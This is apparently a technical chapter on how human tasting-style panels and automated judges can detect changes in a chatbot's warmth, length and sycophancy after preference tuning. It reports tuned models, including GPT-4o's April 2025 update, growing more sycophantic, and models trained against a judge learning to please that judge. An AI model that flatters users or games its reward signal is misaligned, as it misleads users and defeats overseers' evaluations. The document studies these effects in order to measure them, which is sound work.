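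If each assessor gets different prompts, you can't check whether assessors agree about the same response. As a compromise for studies that can't find enough material, Judd and his co-authors suggest dividing participants into groups and giving each group its own set. A panel of ten could form two groups of five.

A developer who wants to confirm a surprising result should also use new prompts. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this for psychology experiments, because repeating a study with the same items may only reproduce effects specific to those items.

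### How many people a panel needs

The usual advice is to have about ten assessors. The most direct evidence comes from *How many judges should one use for sensory descriptive analysis?* (Heymann, Machado and colleagues, 2012). They reanalyzed three studies in which 14 to 22 trained judges had each rated 8 to 30 red wines three times, on 20 to 30 attributes. They used random subsets of the judges to find the smallest number that gave a stable result. That number varied somewhat, but in general at least 8 judges, and preferably 10, seemed sufficient.

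This is useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that ten readers are enough to compare two versions of a model. Random groups of ten from the same 14 judges share most of their members, so they are bound to give similar results. A newly trained panel of ten might differ more. Stability also doesn't measure how likely a panel is to detect a difference of a given size, and Heymann and colleagues advise using more panelists when the differences are subtle. Panels of about ten are common (two thirds of those in the review by Djekic and colleagues had 8 to 12 members), but that doesn't show that they are large enough.

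Much smaller panels can work when the differences are large. In *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design*, Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues (2026) used the median scores of five trained tasters to steer software that was developing a plant-based yogurt. The first recipe scored 10 for tanginess on a 15-point scale, against a target of 5, a gap most panels would notice. After 30 recipes, the best one matched the target profile almost perfectly, though the researchers note that its match score is biased upward because it is the highest of many single evaluations.

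The same bias would affect a developer who tunes many candidates and picks the one the panel rates highest. If 30 candidates are identical and the panel's averages have a standard error of 0.3 points, the highest-rated candidate will appear about 0.6 points better than it is. A second round of ratings for the winner would remove the bias.

How many people a panel needs also depends on how much each rating is worth. The untrained tasters in *TasteBench* agreed very little, with an alpha of 0.077, but their averages still gave a fairly reliable ranking because each product had at least 100 ratings. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of $n$ ratings is about

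$$\frac{0.077\,n}{1 + 0.077\,(n-1)}$$

The reliability of an untrained panel's average rating is 0.45 for 10 people, 0.81 for 50 and 0.89 for 100. An untrained panel of ten would therefore be poorly suited to this task. If training raised the reliability of a single rating to 0.3, ten trained people would be as reliable as 50 untrained ones.

It is unclear whether training would have such an effect, because *TasteBench* had no trained panel for comparison. Its tasters rated how closely each food resembled the animal product it imitated. That is a vaguer question than how warm a response is under a written definition, so untrained readers might agree with each other more than these tasters did.

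### What experienced readers notice

The study by Russell and colleagues is the closest evidence about text. Its five frequent chatbot users read 300 articles, half of them written by AI, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. The researchers gave them no training or feedback. Four other people, who didn't use chatbots for writing, read the first 60 articles. They identified 57 percent of the AI articles but also labelled about 52 percent of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

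After one person did almost perfectly in an early trial, the researchers recruited four more people with similar experience, who also did well. The later articles were new to all five, so luck in the first trial can't explain their success.

Voting helped because the five people were already accurate individually, each judging 91 percent of the articles correctly on average. If five such people make unrelated mistakes, the majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If each were right only 65 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong 24 percent of the time.

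The task was also much easier than comparing two versions of one model. On the first 60 articles, the frequent users' average rates of hits and false alarms correspond to a d-prime of about 3.2. A shift with a d-prime of 1 would be far harder to notice, so this study isn't evidence that a panel of five can detect subtle changes. It does show that experience with the material can matter a great deal. The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words chatbots overused.

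This finding is compatible with Heymann's preference for novices because the two concern different kinds of experience. A good recruit for a text panel may be someone who uses chatbots every day but has never had a job evaluating them.

### Do trained assessors still resemble users?

Training can make assessors less like ordinary users. After ten hours of practice, they may notice a slight increase in hedging that ordinary users would miss, and they may be tired of phrases that most people still find pleasant. Djekic and colleagues cite research from 1969 to 2021 which found that trained tasters are poor at predicting what consumers like. Even so, about 16 percent of the papers they reviewed used trained panels to test liking.

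The standard approach is to have trained assessors measure how the model's behavior changed and leave it to users to say which version they like. For example, the assessors might report that the later version is 0.7 points warmer, while a few hundred users who know nothing about the lexicon say which version they would rather use.

This answers the objection about liking, but users and assessors can also perceive responses differently. If 400 users each compare a pair of responses and 52 percent pick the later version as warmer, the result is well within what chance would produce. The panel could still be right about the 0.7 points, and the developer would have learned that the change is probably too small for most users to notice in one response.

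Panelists and users may also mean different things by the same word. Many users would probably describe a chatbot that has started agreeing with them as friendlier, but the lexicon's definition of warmth doesn't include agreement. A panel could then correctly report that warmth hasn't changed while users say it has. Asking some users to describe the difference in their own words would help the developer see that both are right, and that the panel should check its sycophancy ratings.

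## Which attribute changed, and whether tuning changed it

Suppose a panel rates the later version 0.7 points warmer than the earlier one (p = 0.002), and the developer concludes that tuning made the model warmer. That conclusion depends on four premises, and the p-value is relevant only to the first.

| Premise | What could be wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is too large to be chance | The panel tested a dozen attributes, and one came out significant by luck | Correcting for the number of tests |
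| Assessors were responding to warmth | They liked the responses in general, or noticed something they had no scale for | Edited test responses and a fuller set of scales |
| Only the tuning differed | Somebody also changed the system prompt or a setting | The same starting model, prompts and settings |
| The tuning method caused the change | Training is partly random, and another run might have turned out differently | Several tuning runs |

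A bigger panel helps only with the first premise. If assessors mistake length for warmth, adding more of them makes the result more precise but doesn't correct that error.

### Many attributes, many false alarms

If a panel tests 12 attributes at the 5 percent level and tuning changed none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46$$

This figure assumes that the tests are independent. Ratings of related attributes tend to move together, which lowers the figure somewhat but makes false alarms come in groups. For example, significant increases in both warmth and apology may come from the same chance variation.

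The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 12 attributes, a p-value has to be below 0.0042, and the chance of any false alarm is then at most 5 percent. The warmth result above would pass. But the correction reduces power, so the true difference has to be about 1.5 standard deviations, instead of 1, for ten assessors to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

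The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $k$-th with $0.05 \times k/12$, finds the last one that is below its limit, and accepts that result and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the panel would report five changes. Bonferroni would leave two of these and Benjamini–Hochberg four, because the fourth p-value, 0.015, is below its limit of 0.0167 and the fifth, 0.030, is above its limit of 0.0208.

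The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the average share of false alarms among the reported changes, which suits a search for attributes to test again with new responses. Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm, so it is safer if a single reported change could stop a release. A developer who already suspects one attribute can name it in advance, test it at the full 5 percent level, and correct only for the other 11. This raises the chance of any false alarm to at most 10 percent.

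The tester has to count every test, including those left out of the final report. A panel that looks at 12 attributes separately for five types of prompt is running 60 tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 95 percent.

In *The Salt Flip*, a study of reduced-salt foods, people ticked words from a list of 16 to describe different recipes for four dishes. For one dish, no differences between the recipes remained after correction for multiple tests. For another, people ticked "salty" less often for the version with less salt, but they also ticked "complex", "balanced" and "delicious" less often. Salt may affect all of these qualities, or people may have found the dish disappointing and ticked fewer favorable words of every sort. The correction can't distinguish between these explanations, because the differences could be real under either one.

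### One impression that colors every rating

The halo effect is the tendency for one impression to influence all of a person's ratings. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, and *Effect of Serving Plate Types and Color Cues on Liking* calls it a common error among untrained panelists. An assessor who finds a reply likeable may rate it as warm, complete and concise, even if tuning changed only its opening sentence.

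Correlated ratings don't prove a halo, because the qualities themselves may go together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between trained raters' raw scores for different traits of student essays. Much of that was presumably because good writers are good at several things. After a statistical adjustment for this, the remaining halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 for raters of one set of essays and 0.26 for another, so training doesn't guarantee that a panel is free of halo.

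Expertise may still help raters tell attributes apart. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares experts' and crowd workers' ratings of summaries for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. The experts' scores for coherence and relevance rose and fell together, as did those for consistency and fluency, but the two pairs were almost uncorrelated with each other. Crowd workers separated the four qualities much less. Their overall impression of a summary could have influenced all four scores (a halo effect), or some of them may have entered the same number four times without judging each quality.

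Researchers can measure a panel's halo effect with the same edited responses they use to test its accuracy. Suppose adding a sentence of concern raises warmth ratings by 1 point and completeness ratings by 0.3. A version of the model rated 0.7 points warmer should then gain about 0.2 points in completeness from halo alone, so a gain of that size would not be evidence that its answers had become more complete.

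Asking assessors for their reasons is less reliable. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed PRISM, a public dataset from 2023 in which people around the world rated responses by 21 language models. Among responses to the same prompt, features such as length, formatting and refusal language predicted ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities people had said they cared about. But the reasons people gave for their choices matched their impressions of a response better than they matched its measurable features. An assessor who says a reply "showed more care" may be describing a sincere impression that came mostly from the reply's length.

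Assessors should also not know which version wrote a response. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), evaluators, including language models, gave different kinds of reasons depending on whether a text was labeled as written by a human or an AI. When the labels were swapped, evaluators cited coherence more often, and they cited novelty less often for the text by the French writer Raymond Queneau. A label can therefore affect which qualities people consider as well as the scores they give.

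As another precaution, a panel could rate one attribute at a time, such as warmth for every response in one session and concision in another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this with automated judges, partly because of halo effects in human ratings. However, this takes more reading and can encourage dumping, in which assessors notice something they have no scale for and express it on a scale they do have.

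### Dumping

Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting Response Alternatives in Time-Intensity Scaling*, had panelists rate two drinks repeatedly over 90 seconds. One contained sweetener and an aromatic flavoring, and the other only sweetener. The flavoring raised sweetness ratings more when sweetness was the only scale than when panelists could also rate flavor.

Adding scales can also make ratings less accurate. In one of the experiments, adding the flavor scale lowered the sweetness ratings of unflavored sugar. Clark and Lawless suggest that panelists may have wrongly divided their responses between the scales. A form with 30 attributes could similarly lead assessors to report a little of every attribute.

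If assessors have to rate one attribute at a time, the tester can tell them about all the others beforehand. *Multi-Sip Time–Intensity Evaluation of Retronasal Aroma after Swallowing Oolong Tea Beverage* describes this as a precaution from earlier coffee studies. It may not be enough, because Clark and Lawless found that panelists who had used two scales in a previous session still inflated sweetness when they had only the sweetness scale.

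Dumping does the most harm when it affects one product more than another. In *Dumping effects measured in cream cakes*, 102 untrained people rated the saltiness of nine cakes on a single scale, while 98 selected panelists used either four or eight scales. Average saltiness depended strongly on the rating condition, but the effect did not differ significantly between cakes, so comparisons between them still seemed sound. The experiment was confounded, because the people who used one scale also hadn't been selected for their ability. Even if the result holds for cakes, two versions of a model may differ in the quality that is missing from the form, as Clark and Lawless's drinks did. Dumping then affects one version more, and the panel reports a change in the wrong attribute.

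An "Other" line reduces the risk. When Vodrahalli and colleagues gave raters five specific reasons for a preference plus "other reason(s)", the raters picked "other reason(s)" 8.35 percent of the time. If raters pick "Other" much more often for one version, the list is probably missing something.

Dumping might explain why, in April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers worried about GPT-4o's tone and style but none flagged sycophancy. Perhaps they noticed that the model agreed too readily but described this as a problem with tone because they weren't asked about agreement. This is conjecture. The tone may really have changed, the testers weren't filling in rating scales as far as outsiders know, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, so the idea was available to the testers. A developer could test the explanation on a similar update by giving only half the testers a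 sycophancy scale. If those testers reported less change in tone than the others, dumping would be a likely reason.

### PRISM-X: 530 people and four models

The most informative experiment so far on how people experience a model before and after preference tuning is a sequel to PRISM. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited the original participants back about two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each of them talked to four models:

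- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through Meta's own preference tuning
- a copy tuned with DPO on the ratings of all PRISM participants together
- a personalized copy, tuned on the same data with a variant of DPO that also learned from each person's own ratings
- a Llama model with no further tuning, whose system prompt described the person

Participants typed one opening prompt and saw all four models' answers side by side, in random positions and under labels such as "Model A". They picked the answer they preferred, then talked to all four models, for at least two minutes in total, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They did this four times, once each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. This produced 8,473 conversations.

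People preferred the tuned models, but much of the advantage disappeared when Kirk and her co-authors adjusted for length:

| Compared with the base model | DPO | DPO, adjusted for length | Personalized | Personalized, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds that people chose its first response | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Odds that people ranked it best | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
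| Difference in rating, in points | 4.33 | 2.54 | 5.78 | 3.26 |

On the first response, the DPO model's advantage all but vanished. The ratings gap shrank by about two fifths for both tuned models.

The tuned models' first responses were 71 characters longer on average than those of the base and prompted models pooled together. The prompted model wrote the shortest responses, so the gap with the base model alone, 49 characters (355 compared with 306), is the better estimate of what tuning did.

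On scales from 1 to 10, the tuned models also scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher for specificity. They scored 0.11 lower for willingness to take a position. These comparisons use the same pooled group. The prompted model scored lowest on the first three traits, so the gaps from the base model alone must be somewhat smaller.

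An automated judge, GPT-5.4, scored these traits using written rubrics, and no participant rated them. To check the judge's repeatability, Kirk and colleagues had it score 50 conversations three times for each trait. The intraclass correlations, for which 1 means perfect repeatability, were between 0.89 and 0.94. These values are high, but they show only that the scores were consistent. If the judge scored enthusiasm as sycophancy, it would probably do so all three times.

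The judge may also have had a halo. All three traits that rose were correlated with length, and *LLM Judges as Raters* found an average residual halo of 0.26 across 12 automated judges, about the same as for the human raters with the stronger halo. The three increases may therefore not be three separate findings. A trained panel could help settle this by reading a few hundred of these responses, with sycophancy and friendliness as separate entries in its lexicon.

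The direction of the changes is plausible, though, because conversations that scored higher on the same three traits also got higher ratings from participants, even after adjusting for length. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more rating points. Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern, since tuning should amplify whatever tends to earn reward.

### Simulated participants

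Kirk et al. also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and stated preferences. In one condition, GPT-4o ranked the real person's conversations. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking.

The simulated users reproduced the average popularity of the four models almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. They were much worse at predicting individuals:

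| Who ranked the models | How often the top choice matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The same person's ratings, turned into a ranking | 68.8% |

Position also affected GPT-4o's rankings far more than people's. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 44.9 percent of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2 percent of the time. People ranked the first model best 24.1 percent of the time and the last model best 28.6 percent of the time.

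The models' responses scored 0.41 points higher on sycophancy with simulated users than with people, nearly as large a difference as the 0.50 associated with tuning. This is the more worrying result for anyone planning a panel. The simulated users were gushing and wrote polished prose, while real users were terse and rarely flattered the model. The models tended to become more sycophantic when a person did, but slightly less sycophantic when a simulated user did.

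If a panel will read multi-turn conversations, the developer should therefore have real people talk to the models where possible. Using the same simulated user for both versions makes the comparison fair, but it measures the shift in a situation that real users rarely create.

### When tuning caused the length

In PRISM-X, the base model and the two tuned copies had the same system prompt and answered the same opening prompts, so the tuned copies wrote more because of tuning. Adjusting the figures for length therefore removes part of tuning's effect rather than a bias. The adjusted figures would be the true effect if length were a confounder, meaning something outside the tuning that affected both the comparison and the ratings. This would be the case if, for example, collection software had cut off one version's responses after 200 words.

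The total effect of tuning on a rating then has two parts. In the simplest linear model,

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + (\text{extra length}) \times (\text{effect of length on the rating})$$

Adjusting for length removes the part of tuning's effect that comes from longer responses. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, so the DPO model's extra 49 characters would multiply them by about 1.25. That accounts for most of the model's advantage, which was an odds ratio of 1.31. Tuning made people prefer the model's first responses, mainly by making them longer. Reporting only the length-adjusted odds ratio of 1.02 would wrongly suggest that participants hadn't preferred them.

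The adjusted figures for rankings and ratings are harder to interpret because they adjust for the length of the whole conversation. People may talk more to a model they like, so adjusting for length can remove some of the preference the figures are meant to measure. Kirk and colleagues point out this ambiguity and look at the first response for that reason.

Warmth is also hard to separate from length, because kind words make a reply longer. In the lexicon's anchors for the cancelled flight, the warm reply has 24 words and the cold one has seven, although both give the same advice. If tuning adds a sentence of concern to every response, warmth and length increase together, and adjusting for length could make a real increase in warmth look like zero.

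Matching responses by length can also leave the panel comparing responses that are atypical of both versions. Suppose the earlier version usually writes about 100 words and the later one about 200, and the panel compares only pairs in which both wrote around 150. The earlier version's responses are then unusually long for it, perhaps because they are especially sympathetic, and the later version's are unusually short.

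What to do about length depends on what the developer wants to know:

| Question | Treatment of length |
|---|---|
| Will users find the new version warmer? | Leave it alone |
| Did tuning change anything besides length? | Ask both versions for the same length, or match pairs and report the result beside the unadjusted one |
| Do assessors mistake length for warmth? | Add or cut neutral sentences in test responses and see whether warmth ratings move |
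| Did a different length limit affect one version? | Collect the responses again with the same limit, and adjust only if that is impossible |

Asking models for a given length may not fully control how much they write. The system prompts in PRISM-X set a target of around 50 words for every model, and the tuned ones still wrote more. Asking for a length also changes the situation, since most users don't set a word limit.

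As Wu and colleagues note, longer responses give any pattern more chances to appear. If a stock phrase occurs on average twice per thousand words in both versions, about 18 percent of 100-word responses will contain it, compared with 26 percent of 150-word responses. Users of the longer version meet the phrase more often per response, even though its rate per word hasn't changed. Reporting both the share of responses containing the phrase and its rate per thousand words shows the difference.

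### What a causal claim needs

Even if the panel is right that the later version is warmer, something other than tuning may be the cause. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its responses had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three product changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made the model seem forgetful. On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to write less. A panel comparing responses from February and April might have described the differences accurately but would have been wrong to attribute them to tuning.

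A change to the system prompt can also hide an effect of training. Anthropic had found Claude Opus 4.7 quite verbose compared with its predecessor, and released it on the same day as the instruction to write less. Someone who compared the two models in Claude Code, each with the system prompt used at the time, might have found little difference in length even though the new model was wordier.

Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, an instruction caused a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew it. Because the instruction hurt both models, the comparison showed that the prompt was the cause.

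To attribute a change to tuning, the developer has to start from one model, tune a copy of it, and give both the same system prompt, user prompts and settings. A public model's name isn't enough to identify the starting model. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model on September 25, 2026, three days after launch, without changing the name that customers used to request it. Responses collected under that name before and after that date came from two different models.

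If the tuning combined several changes, as OpenAI's April 2025 update did, the panel can measure only their joint effect. To find out what the thumbs-up signal contributed, OpenAI could have trained another copy with every change except that signal and had a panel compare it with the updated model. With four changes, leaving out each in turn takes four extra models. Showing fully how the changes interact requires testing every combination, which takes 16 models in all.

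A developer may also want to know whether people's preferences mattered, or whether any further training on the same responses would have had a similar effect. The developer can check by tuning a second copy of the model after randomly swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels. If that copy becomes just as warm, the preferences didn't cause the warmth.

The remaining difficulty is that tuning involves chance. The order of the training examples is usually random, for instance, so tuning the same model twice on the same data gives two somewhat different models. Let $\tau_R$ be the standard deviation of the change in warmth between runs, and $s$ the panel's standard error for one run. If a separate panel rates each of $m$ runs, the standard error for the average effect of the method is

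$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau_R^2 + s^2}{m}}$$

For the 0.7-point change, $s$ is 0.16. If $\tau_R$ were 0.4, the standard error for a single run would be 0.43, and 0.7 points would no longer be clear evidence that the method makes models warmer. Even a perfect panel could only reduce the standard error to 0.4, while four runs would reduce it to about 0.22.

One run is not enough to estimate $\tau_R$. PRISM-X describes a single training configuration and no repeat runs, so its evidence about this way of tuning is weaker than its 530 participants might suggest. Its two tuned models both gave longer answers than the base model and were both more popular, which is some reassurance. However, they shared nearly all their training data and settings, and a different dataset might have produced shorter answers.

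Several runs matter when a developer is deciding whether to drop a reward signal or use it again for the next model. They aren't needed to judge the model users will get, because if a panel finds that model too sycophantic, it makes no difference to users that another run might have been fine.

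## Automated judges compared with panels in bias and power

An automated judge can score so many responses that random error nearly disappears from its averages. But if the judge is consistently wrong in the same direction, scoring more responses doesn't reduce that bias.

In the simplest model, a judge's score is the rating a trained panel would give the response on average, plus a bias $b$ and some random noise. If the true shift in warmth is $\delta$ and the judge scores $n$ responses from each version, the difference between its two averages is

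$$\delta + (b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{earlier}}) + \text{noise}$$

The noise in the difference between the two versions' mean scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single score and $n$ is the number of scores per version. A bias that is the same for both versions cancels out, as it does for an assessor who rates everything high, so only a bias that differs between the versions creates a false shift.

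Suppose tuning didn't change warmth, but the judge overrates the later version by 0.1 standard deviations relative to the earlier one. With 2,000 responses per version, the standard error of the difference is 0.032 standard deviations, so the expected test statistic is 0.1/0.032, or about 3.2, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. Scoring more responses raises the chance of falsely finding a significant change, from 17 percent with 200 responses per version to 89 percent with 2,000.

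A differential bias usually arises because the judge's scores also depend on something else that tuning changed. If the later version's responses are 0.4 standard deviations longer, and each standard deviation of length adds 0.25 to the judge's warmth score, the differential bias is 0.1.

Judges that answer yes or no can also understate a real shift. Suppose a judge flags 90 percent of the refusals that contain an apology (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 30 percent of those that don't (a specificity of 70 percent). If 20 percent of refusals contain an apology, the judge will flag 42 percent. If tuning raises the true share to 40 percent, it will flag 54 percent, so a 20-point increase looks like 12 points. When the error rates are the same for both versions, the judge understates real shifts but doesn't produce false ones. Now suppose the true share stays at 20 percent, but the later version's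 refusals are warmer and the judge wrongly flags 40 percent of those without an apology. It will then flag 50 percent of that version's refusals, a false increase of 8 points.

### What judges react to

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested 15 automated judges for bias. Seven were ordinary language models, and eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Each judge picked the better of two responses, then picked again after the researchers changed something that shouldn't matter. Because judges sometimes change their verdicts by chance, the researchers also sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat from the share that changed after the edit. The repeat serves the same purpose as a same-version control.

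Emotional tone affected the typed decision models most. In that test, both responses to a mathematics or science question were meant to be correct, but one was clearer. A typical decision model picked the clearer response 99 percent of the time, but only 42 percent of the time when that response had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. If tuning made a chatbot more cheerful without changing the content of its answers, a judge like this might well rate them as worse. The language models from 2026 were less biased, although the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

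These judges were choosing the better response, so tone was a distraction. A judge that rates warmth should measure tone, and length is more likely to bias its ratings.

Two studies disagree about whether automated judges favor longer responses. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses with expert preferences. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all of them. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of those 21 judges clearly preferred longer responses: Llama 3.3 70B (0.44, where zero means no preference), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24). GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter responses.

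The results probably conflict because the second test used pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, whereas MT-Bench responses differ naturally in length and in many other ways. In pairs where one response was a truncated copy, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88 percent of the time, so they could tell missing content from padding, even though three of them rewarded padding too. The expansion test is more relevant for a developer whose model has become wordier. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judges that also handle images, which were more vulnerable to wordiness than to the order of the responses.

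Order bias is the easiest to deal with. All eight decision models changed verdicts when the two responses swapped places, while the 2026 language models hardly did. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results prevents this bias from favoring either version, but the bias still reduces power. If a judge goes by position half the time, a 60 percent preference for one version will look like 55 percent.

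Judges may also favor responses from their own model family. *MM-JudgeBias* reports this tendency on average, but in *Judging the Judges* the preferences varied and didn't always match the judge's own family. This should matter less in a before-and-after comparison, because both versions belong to the same family. The exception is when the judge also supplied the reward for tuning, because the later version was then trained to score well with that judge, much as the April 2025 update of GPT-4o was trained to earn thumbs-up clicks.

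Automated judges of how a model refuses have been tested less. The nearest evidence comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which compared human and automated labels of whether answers to moral questions committed to a verdict. Human labels matched those of a Claude Opus judge on 88 percent of 116 answers and those of a GPT judge on 78 percent of 120. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases. When the human and the judge both thought an answer had committed, they agreed on its direction in 173 of 174 cases. Nearly all the disagreement was about whether an answer had committed at all. An automated judge would probably have the same trouble deciding whether a vague answer counts as a refusal.

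Agreement between human and automated judges also depends heavily on the attribute being rated. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions of empathic communication. A developer who has validated a judge on concision therefore can't assume it will rate warmth well.

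### Repeatable judges that are wrong

Developers often check a judge by running it twice. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested this way, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, at 0.992 out of 1, but its share of verdicts for the first response was 19 percentage points away from an even split. A judge that always picked the first response would have perfect repeatability, even though its verdicts wouldn't depend on what the responses said. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had high repeatability, at 0.988, with a smaller gap of 12.5 points.

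Comparing the judge with people is a better check, but the usual agreement figures can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench, matched the experts on 85 percent of pairs but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 85 percent agreement on three equally common labels (A, B and tie) would give a kappa of 0.77. The 85 percent excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them, so the judge probably handled ties badly. That is a serious weakness when the two model versions differ only slightly and many pairs should be ties.

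Even genuine agreement with people limits a judge's bias only loosely. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people on 90 percent of responses can still overstate or understate a rate by 10 percentage points if all its mistakes go the same way. If it overstates the rate for one version of the model and understates it for the other, two identical versions can appear to differ by 20 points.

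Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies in which researchers validate a judge and then run ordinary tests on its scores. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when the judge's agreement with people was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers usually call "almost perfect". The rate fell to the intended 5 percent only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no judgments, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37 percent of the time.

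Better agreement makes the problem worse because, under the formula for noise, it reduces the judge's noise. The test compares the judge's differential bias with that noise, so the same bias is more likely to produce a significant result when the judge is precise.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics. The models' average scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters on a random sample, and a test on those averages found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. Averaging their scores didn't remove the bias because the models shared it, even though they came from six different companies.

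### Three judges and three people on DPO-tuned models

In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2026) provide a rare comparison of automated judges with people on preference-tuned models. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with DPO in two ways, adjusting either every layer or only a selected block of layers. Two automated judges, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5, compared the resulting versions on 1,000 prompts, and a blinded panel of three people compared them on 120.

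The table shows the net preference for the version with the selected block, which is its wins minus its losses per 100 comparisons:

| Model | Evaluator | Net preference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DeepSeek-v4-pro | −4.3 | −8.7 to 0.2 |
| Qwen | Panel | −8.9 | −20.3 to 2.8 |
| Llama | DeepSeek-v4-pro | −6.1 | −11.0 to −1.3 |
| Llama | Panel | −6.9 | −19.7 to 6.1 |

GPT-5.5 gave −2.9 for Qwen and −7.7 for Llama. All the estimates are negative, but only the judges' estimates for Llama are significant. The panel's intervals are about 2.6 times as wide as DeepSeek's, mostly because the panel saw about an eighth as many prompts.

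On individual prompts, the judges and the panel often disagreed. DeepSeek matched the panel's majority 40 percent of the time for Qwen and 58 percent for Llama, while GPT-5.5 matched it 49 and 66 percent of the time. Picking at random among the three possible outcomes (a win for either version or a tie) would give 33 percent. The panelists also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.40 for Qwen and 0.51 for Llama, so no judge could have matched all of them.

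Disagreements about individual prompts can cancel out in an average, as they did for the simulated users in PRISM-X. The panel's intervals are too wide to show whether that happened here. For Qwen, the panel's estimate was about twice DeepSeek's and three times GPT-5.5's, but chance could explain either gap.

The study has other limits as evidence about panels. The panelists were the three researchers, who read Chinese translations of responses that the judges evaluated in English. Both versions in this comparison had been tuned, so it didn't test a model before and after tuning. A third judge, Qwen3-Max, scored 16 qualities including tone and conciseness, but the panelists only said which response they preferred. The study therefore can't show whether judges detect the same change in style that people do.

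### Correcting a judge with human ratings

A developer doesn't have to choose between the judge and the panel. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores everything, people rate a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is. Let $J_i$ be the judge's estimate of how much warmer the later version's response to prompt $i$ is, and $H_j$ the panel's estimate for prompt $j$. With $N$ prompts that only the judge has scored and $n$ that both have, the estimated shift is

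$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j - J_j\right)$$

Suppose the judge measures an average increase of 0.50 points over 2,000 prompts. On another 60 prompts, chosen at random, the judge measures an increase of 0.55 and the panel 0.25. The judge appears to overstate the shift by 0.30 points, so the corrected estimate is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 points.

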